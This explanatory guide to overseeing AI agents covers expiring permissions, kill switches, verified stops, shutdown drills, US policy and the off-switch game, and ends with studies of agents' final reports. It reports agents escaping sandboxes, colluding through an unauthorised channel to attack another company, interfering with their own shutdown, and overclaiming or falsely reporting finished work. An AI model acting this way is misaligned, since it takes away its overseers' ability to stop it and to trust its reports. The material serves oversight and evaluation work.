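An overseer who wants to stop the agent but can't reach it can withhold the renewal and wait 105 seconds. She then knows that the agent is no longer starting actions, even without an acknowledgement. She can know this only if the runtime enforces the expiry. If the runtime merely tells the model when the permission expires, the model may carry on.

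The limit holds only if the runtime cuts off any action that exceeds 45 seconds. The 60 seconds should run from the moment the overseer's device sent the renewal, and both clocks have to agree. If the permission ran from arrival, a renewal that spent 30 seconds in the network would extend it by 30 seconds. If the main agent can give a subagent a fresh 60-second permission just before its own expires, the subagent may still be acting after 165 seconds. A subagent's permission should therefore expire no later than that of the agent that started it.

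The runtime can also shorten the delay by starting an action only if enough time remains on the permission to finish it. The agent then stops within 60 seconds. If a renewal arrives every ten seconds, at least 50 seconds always remain, so even the longest action can start at any time. The same check can keep the agent from starting a sequence that it must not leave half-finished unless enough time remains to complete it. A 20-second permission with the original rule would limit the delay to 65 seconds, but any connection failure longer than 20 seconds would halt the work.

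Automatic renewals show that the overseer's device is connected, not that she is paying attention. Her phone could renew the permission all night while she sleeps. For a long run, the phone might send a renewal every ten seconds, and the overseer might have to confirm every few hours that the run should continue.

Other systems can enforce a time limit too. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time. Once they expired, the mailing service would reject the shop agent's requests even if the runtime had failed to stop it. Such credentials often last much longer than 60 seconds, so they are better as a backup than as the main way to stop the agent.

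### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, after it had been slow to stop an agent in training. In September the agent, an internal model, got around the internet restrictions in its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that staff received an alert within 15 minutes. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the job didn't stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

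OpenAI already had a stricter written policy. According to SecurityWeek, the policy, from August, requires staff to pause an activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false. Such a deadline doesn't help much if nobody is sure what the automatic system has done.

Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* how Control Room works. Each research job sends its identification number with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses its requests once someone has stopped it. OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because they are few and uniform, while researchers constantly change the code of their jobs. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests.

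An engineer or a monitoring system can order the agent to stop. According to Clubic, OpenAI lets the monitoring system stop a job without waiting for a person if the case is serious enough, which should remove much of the delay seen in September.

OpenAI, as quoted by NDTV, says Control Room makes further progress by a job impossible within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction to stop it. This limit does not include the time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and send the instruction, although some reports count the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store that saves the engines from requesting a new authorisation every time. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

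Control Room cuts off the model's output, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says that the underlying research process may continue. A program the agent had already started could therefore keep copying files or sending data. Other research jobs carry on as normal. Control Room also doesn't cover ChatGPT or the models OpenAI's customers use, which have separate shutdown mechanisms.

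The 35-second limit is OpenAI's own figure, and Clubic notes that no independent body has published a check of it. According to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used the system or how many of the resulting stops were false alarms.

### What makes a stop verified

A verified stop is one established by evidence that no further action occurs. The agent's statement that it has stopped doesn't count, and neither does a reply from the runtime that covers only the main loop. For the shop's emails, the overseer could check the following:

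| Question | Evidence | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Have all three agents ended? | The runtime lists no running process for any of them. | A program that one of them started on another machine |
| Is their access gone? | The mailing service rejects a test request that uses their credential. | A second credential that nobody listed |
| Can anything restart them? | The scheduler no longer contains the reminder, and the triggers are off. | A job in a system that nobody checked |
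| Have the effects ended? | The service's own log shows no new email, and its queue is empty. | An effect that starts after the overseer stops watching |

The overseer has to watch for longer than the longest delay that could hide an action. Ten minutes without activity after 14:00 would be enough to rule out actions still waiting in the service's three-minute queue, but not the reminder due at 18:00. A lack of log entries is also evidence of a stop only if the log would have recorded the activity. The overseer can therefore verify a stop only for particular systems and a particular period, and should record both.

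As with progress reports, the best evidence that the agent has stopped comes from the systems that received its requests. A runtime log may end when the runtime does, but the mailing service keeps recording whatever reaches it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, makes the same argument and calls the agent's account of itself "just a claim, not evidence". Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

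### Stand-down drills

An overseer who first tests her stop button during an emergency is likely to discover its weaknesses when she most needs it to work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a proposal from November 2026, calls for a stand-down drill before an agent gets access to any system. The organisation tells the agent to stand down, then checks that it has lost access to systems and stopped all activity. The organisation must also run this drill with agents that work together as a team.

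The shop could run such a drill with a copy of its mailing system and invented customers:

1. Start the agents and wait until one is in the middle of a batch, both subagents are active and the reminder is in the scheduler.
2. Press stop without warning the agents, and note the time.
3. Record when the last tool call ends and when the last email leaves the service.
4. Try to use the agents' credentials.
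5. Move the test system's clock past 18:00 and see whether the reminder goes out.
6. Repeat the drill with the connection cut, so that only the lapsing permission can stop the agents.

Groups of agents can fail in ways that a drill with one agent wouldn't reveal. If the overseer stops one subagent, the main agent may see that the subagent's work is unfinished and start a replacement. If two agents share a credential, withdrawing it to stop one also stops the other, possibly in the middle of an action. A stopped agent may have left a message asking another to continue its work. The drill should therefore include stopping one member, the agent that directs the others, and the whole group at once.

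The proposal cites a case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test got around their isolation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the testing organisation METR, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. In such a group, a drill based on the channels the operators know about would miss the most important one.

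Stopping a large group also requires each agent to stop very reliably. If each agent stops 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all 700 stop is 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. If each stops 99% of the time, the chance is less than 0.1%. Real failures are often not independent, since one fault in a shared runtime can affect every agent. But the calculation shows why a central block on model output or credentials is better than 700 separate orders.

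A few successful drills aren't strong evidence of reliability. After 20 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 successes in a row to lower that limit to 1%. A company can automate drills on a test system and repeat them whenever it changes the runtime, the model or the agent's tools.

### The official guide and the bills in Congress

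On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The agencies use the US government's term "super intelligence" for these systems. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document says operators should build mechanisms to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. After an incident, operators should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agents accessed and remove anything that would let an agent return.

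The agencies also ask operators to prepare shutdown policies for when a control fails, or when a monitor goes down or shows signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Like an expired permission, a monitor outage is therefore a reason to consider stopping the agent. Before a restart, operators should check that the shutdown mechanisms, monitors, logs and access limits all work. National Law Review adds that they should confirm that the improved controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it.

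The guide covers much of what a verified stop requires, but it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, not offices that use them. TechRadar also criticises its list of layers to monitor (the model, its software, the computer and the network) for omitting identities and access tokens. A deployed agent acts through these, so an operator who followed only that list could overlook a credential still in use.

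Members of Congress want to require that the largest AI systems can be stopped. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends. IT Brew also mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button".

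The House bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to keep the ability to slow or stop these systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order operators to do so after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the government's order, and the government would have no switch of its own. The company might begin by limiting access or disabling one capability, and would then confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials could check this through audits, operational data or inspections. The bill thus provides for verification, but of a whole service rather than one overseer's run.

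Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that preceded it. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and applies to systems offered to outside users, but the attack began in a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. He also doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. His second objection is stronger, because someone would have to notice the incident, report it and consult other officials before the government could issue an order.

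### The ability to stop an agent and its incentive to accept a stop

A stop button gives the overseer a way to stop the agent, but the agent may still have a reason to resist or avoid it. This matters more as agents get better at finding ways around controls. In a blog post for the software company Waxell, Kelly reports that some models in controlled experiments have interfered with their own shutdown, even after being instructed to allow it.

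*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that learns from rewards. It can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, a person interrupts the robot outside and carries it back in. Suppose fetching earns 1 point and sorting earns 0.6. If the person interrupts half of the trips and those trips earn nothing, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside even though its owner still wants boxes fetched.

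Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, interruptions don't change what it learns to do when nobody interrupts it. It then learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's choices, so whether it distorts learning depends on how the agent updates its estimates. Two common methods differ in a single term:

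Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is the weight given to later rewards. If a person forces the next action, Sarsa uses that action in its estimate, which lowers the value it gives the earlier choice. Q-learning uses the best available action even if the person forces a different one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent still gets enough chances to try every action, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof doesn't cover agents built on language models, which usually don't update their training during a run.

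The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, concerns an agent's decision at a single moment. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know for certain. It can act, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows U and chooses correctly, the expected values are:

acting = E[U]

switching itself off = 0

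letting the person decide = E[max(U, 0)]

Letting the person decide is never worth less than the other two options, because the person allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, while letting the person decide is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone because it can learn something about U from the person's decision.

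The robot has less reason to let the person decide as it becomes more certain or she becomes less reliable. If she makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, letting her decide is still worth 4.4. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7, and it does better to ignore her if she is wrong more than about 2% of the time. A robot that is confidently mistaken about what she wants would make the same calculation and keep going.

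## Checking the final report and taking the work back

A run usually ends with a message from the agent, and many overseers read nothing else. The agent may have taken hundreds of steps the overseer never saw. She has to decide from the message whether to rely on the result, what she still has to do herself, and whether she can safely work on the same files again.

### What the report has to settle

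Suppose the office manager asks an agent to read 60 supplier contracts and list those that renew automatically unless the company cancels in time. An hour later the agent writes, "I've reviewed all 60 contracts. Seven renew automatically before 31 March, and the attached table gives the last day to cancel each one. No other contract needs action."

The manager compares two of the seven dates with the contracts, finds them correct and closes the window. But the cleaning contract is a scanned image, and the agent's reading tool returned an empty page for it. The agent took the number 60 from the list of file names. The cleaning contract will renew for two years unless she cancels it by Friday. She couldn't have found this gap by checking the table, because the table leaves out both the contracts that the agent read and cleared and any that it never read.

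A better report would cover five matters:

| Matter | Entry |
|---|---|
| Done | The agent read 59 of the 60 contracts. Seven renew automatically before 31 March. |
| Not done | The cleaning contract is a scan without readable text. Nobody has checked it. |
| Assumed | A notice period of "three months" means calendar months. Unsigned amendments don't apply. |
| Still running | No program is running. Seven reminders in the manager's calendar will go off on the dates in the table. |
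| Control | The agent made its last change at 16:20 and will change nothing more without a new instruction. The manager decides what to cancel. |

The first two entries add up to 60, so the manager can see that every contract is accounted for. The assumptions are choices the agent made for her, and she may know that the company honours its unsigned amendments. The entry for running work matters because a final message doesn't always mean the work is over. In one experiment, agents ended eight of 200 runs without delivering the promised review, sometimes with a message that the work was still under way.

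### How often agents claim to have read everything

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that an agent's run leaves three records: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls and its final report. The model writes the plan and the report, but the runtime records the log, so an overseer can use the log to check the other two.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, made this comparison in 1,140 runs. In each of the five scenarios of their test, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The five tasks are auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from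 519 documents. The instructions asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review. Twelve models did each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involved code.

A program measured coverage by searching the tool results for lines that occur in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one such line appeared, but its name alone was not enough. This measure is lenient, since in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Another run counted as full coverage when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines.

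Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Each collection fit in the context windows of the eight proprietary models, so lack of space doesn't explain why those models left files untouched. An agent may have good reason to search a large collection selectively, as long as it tells the overseer. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, therefore compared each incomplete run's final message and saved brief with the list of untouched files to decide whether the agent had disclosed that it hadn't covered everything.

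The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each collection, such as full payment-card numbers in a database. The table shows how often agents missed the defects.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| It left files out and disclosed this | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| It left files out without mentioning it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
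| It left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. These outcomes made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claims of complete coverage were also unreliable in these runs. More than half would have been false even if all 366 agents that touched every file had made one.

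In one run, Claude Opus 5 checked the payments service and reported that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". It had not opened 46 of them, including the one with the only defect it missed. GPT-5.6 Terra worded its report on the same service more carefully, writing that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but it had seen text from only 136, and a hurried reader would probably assume it had read them all.

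Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file, mostly because of the text they had not read. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had reached them, and 1.8% when any of those lines had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many were reviewing proofs, where defects were hardest to spot. But their overseers knew that the review was partial.

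Reading a file doesn't guarantee that the agent checked it, either. When the researchers gave a model only a faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved it. In those runs it also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none.

The judge was fairly consistent. It assessed each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or just hadn't mentioned the gap. The verdicts could still be wrong, since a judge could misread the same phrase every time. Coverage was measured without a model, so that measure doesn't have this weakness.

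The 67.9% comes from only five scenarios. Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaims, so the figure isn't a rate for everyday work. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have affected how the models compare.

They suspect that training contributes to the problem, because a grader who sees a convincing final message may reward it whether or not the agent did the work. They didn't test this explanation. OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims in its o3 model by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

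### Whether subagents make the report more reliable

An agent can divide a large review among subagents so that each has less to read. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in 600 runs and forbidding them in another 600. The last row of the table is derived from their counts.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
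| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, because reviews that remained incomplete were more likely to be misleading when subagents were used. The last row matters more to an overseer who receives a single report, and it shows an improvement with subagents. The rise among incomplete reviews is also hard to interpret, because subagents completed many reviews that would otherwise have had gaps, and the reviews that stayed incomplete may differ from those. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception to the overall improvement, with 45 misleading reports in 100 runs without subagents and 48 with them.

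Delegation can also introduce false claims into the report. The main agent may have only its subagents' claims to work from, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass these on without verifying them. The runtime can reduce this risk by combining all the agents' logs and giving the main agent a list of unread files before it writes the report.

### False success and misreporting in other work

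If the agent's task was a review, it left no changes to check, so the overseer has to look for gaps in the log. If the task was to change something, she can compare the agent's report with the system itself. Advani did this for 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, the customer-service tasks described earlier. In that study, a false success is a run in which the agent reports a completed action, such as a refund, but the database shows that the task failed.

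Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended in false success. The share was just under half for airline and retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks. False claims may be rarer in telecom tasks because the simulated customer can check the phone, but the comparison rests on 15 cases in a single domain. These percentages cover only failed runs, so they don't show an overseer how far to trust a claim of success. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 12% of those claims were false in airline and retail tasks, and less than 1% in telecom tasks.

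Advani also examined older models, including GPT-4o, on AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated apps for email, payments and music. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. In 75.8% of the failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded success. This figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success. In many of the runs with false success reports, the agent had looked things up but changed nothing.

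Misreporting also occurs in ordinary programming. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as a false claim that a test had passed. That is roughly 3,600 episodes, so at most about 18% of sessions contained one.

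The true number could be higher or lower, because Tang and colleagues could count only the misreports that a developer noticed and mentioned. Among problems of any kind whose resolution was visible in the conversation, the agent corrected only 3% without an objection. Misalignment became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of it. The growth in that share was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools, so it may partly reflect a shift from one to the other.

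*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted that the report was wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of these cases, the agent had overstated its success. One agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup, but its code discarded every command that should have created the tables. These admissions are weak evidence by themselves, like the OpenClaw agent's confession to Yue. The discarded commands are better evidence because anyone can find them in the code.

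### Accurate reports that the overseer cannot use

A true report can still fail to inform the overseer. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that had surveyed research on answering questions about long documents. It reported that one result was "exactly R07's stated failure mode". The agent's search tool had labelled a paper R07, but the person who had asked for the survey had never seen that label.

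The researchers measured this problem separately from accuracy, using a second model as a stand-in for the reader. The reader model saw only what the requester had seen: the requester's own messages and files, and the agent's earlier replies. It worked in two steps:

1. It wrote down the questions a requester would need answered to understand the reply, such as "Which paper does R07 refer to?"
2. It looked for each answer in the reply and the earlier material, and had to quote the passage that contained it.

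A reply failed if it left any question unanswered, was in the wrong language, or didn't answer the request. Five people also judged 300 of the replies, and the reader model agreed with their majority verdict on 82%.

Eight models each worked on four scripted research and business projects, and 54% of their 480 replies failed. Failure was more common after longer stretches of independent work, at 70% when the agent had called tools in three or more turns before replying and 48% when it had called none. Of the failed replies, 46% referred to material the requester had never seen, and 42% used a label the agent had invented. More than half of these labels first appeared in the agent's notes, memory or tool calls.

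Jiang and colleagues then had the models write 256 of the replies again under different conditions. By default, 52% failed. Telling the model that the user had seen only the conversation made no clear difference, with a failure rate of 50%. A message just before the reply that specified its contents reduced the rate to 43%. It asked for the following:

- the answer to the latest request, before anything else;
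- what the agent did, the result and the next step;
- where the requester can check the evidence;
- a definition of every name the requester hasn't seen.

Having a second model rewrite the finished reply to meet these requirements worked best, with a failure rate of 36%. Human judges, who didn't know which version they were reading, also rejected fewer of the rewritten replies (32% compared with 52%). The second model needs the run's log as well as the reply, or it can't explain what R07 was.

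Rewriting the replies for clarity also made them more accurate. A separate check against the log found an average of 1.41 errors and omissions per reply by default, 1.07 with the list of requirements and 1.13 after rewriting. Since about one per reply remained, an overseer shouldn't treat a clear report as verified.

The results for individual models show that a model that writes clearly may be no more candid about what it left out, so she needs to judge the two qualities separately. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of unusable replies, at 82%, but the lowest rate of misleading reports among incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of unusable replies, at 30%, but about 95% of its incomplete reviews were misleading. The tasks were too different to rank the models from these results.

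### What people find when they read the trace

Some systems show the overseer a trace, a readable version of the log with the agent's explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors using a trace. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They followed an agent that used a web browser in Magentic-UI, an interface that lists every step.

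In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of the affected participants noticed. In another task, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, according to its log. The participant believed this, although the browser showed only two.

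The second study compared three summaries of the trace. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show a sensible sequence of steps without showing that one of them went wrong.

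In the third study, the researchers combined the trace with a list of requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions. Clicking an entry showed the relevant step and screenshot. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

The new display seems to have saved time. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace, though the difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

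Participants' confidence changed more than their accuracy. When they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the ordinary trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green tick beside each requirement may have contributed, since it appeared whenever the agent's own trace presented the requirement as met. The study is too small to measure these effects precisely, but it gives good reason not to judge a display by how confident its users feel.

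### Reading, sampling and independent checks

An overseer who doubts a report can read the trace, check a sample of the claims, or run a check that doesn't rely on the agent's account.

| Method | What it catches | What it easily misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | Unwanted assumptions, poor sources and odd decisions | A small error in a sensible-looking process, or a step the agent never took | Almost four minutes per answer in the study above, and more for longer runs |
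| Sampling claims | Errors that affect many items | A single bad item | A few minutes per claim, however long the run was |
| Independent checks | Every case of the error that the check tests for | Errors that nobody thought to test for | Time to set up, then little for each run |

A small random sample quickly reveals widespread errors but can easily miss an isolated one. In the payments review, Claude Opus 5 had not read 46 of the 221 files. If the overseer had picked five files at random and searched the log for their text, she would have had a 69% chance of picking at least one unread file, or 91% with ten files. But if the office manager had checked ten of her 60 contracts at random, she would have had only a 17% chance of picking the cleaning contract. The overseer should choose the sample herself after she receives the report, because an agent that picks its own examples may pick the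 ones it has read.

Companies with thousands of runs can use a program to decide which reports people should check first. Advani trained a simple one on the wording of past runs. When it flagged 10% of the runs for review, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The program needs examples from the company's own work, because its accuracy dropped sharply when it moved in either direction between airline and retail tasks.

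There is no need to sample files to find out whether their text reached the agent, because a program could compare all 60 contracts with the text that the reading tool returned. It would flag the cleaning contract. AppWorld suggests another check that a program could run. If a task requires a change and the log contains no action that could have made one, the claim of success is false.

Neither check would reveal that the agent had misread a notice period. The manager can look for such mistakes by rereading a few contracts the agent cleared, or by having a second agent read them all without seeing the first agent's table. With a second agent, she would need to look only at the contracts on which the two disagree, though two copies of the same model may make the same mistake. Before the run, she can also add an invented contract with a known cancellation date to a copy of the folder. If the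 agent's table leaves it out, she knows the review failed at least once.

The manager should focus her checking where an error would do the most harm. A program can check that the report covers all 60 contracts, and she can read the cancellation clauses of the five most expensive ones herself. She should read the trace if the result surprises her or the agent had to make choices she couldn't have specified in advance.

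### Taking the work back

Once the manager has accepted the report, somebody has to take charge of the remaining work. The seven contracts in the table still need cancelling. She may assume that the agent will send the cancellation letters because it found the contracts, but its task ended with the list. If nobody settles who will send them, the cancellation deadlines will pass. If she and the agent both send letters, the agent in a follow-up run, some suppliers will receive two.

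None of the studies above tested this handover. The pilots' exchange of "you have the flight controls" offers a model. For the contracts, it could go like this:

1. The agent reports that it has made its last change, and the runtime confirms that nothing the agent started is still active.
2. The agent lists the open items: seven possible cancellations, one unread contract and seven reminders.
3. The manager names an owner for each. She will read the cleaning contract today, the bookkeeper will send the letters, and the reminders will move to the bookkeeper's calendar.
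4. The agent repeats the list of owners, and the manager corrects it if necessary.
5. The runtime withdraws the agent's access to the folder and records the time.

The manager can also take back only part of the work. If she wants the agent to read a better scan of the cleaning contract, she can let it keep access to that file and take back everything else. The limits from the original agreement should stay pinned until the agent finishes.

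A later run should start from the folder's current contents, because the agent's notes may still describe 60 contracts after the company has cancelled seven.

The manager should keep the log after the agent's access ends. If a supplier sends an unexpected renewal bill in April, the manager will need the log to find out whether the agent misread the contract or never received its text.
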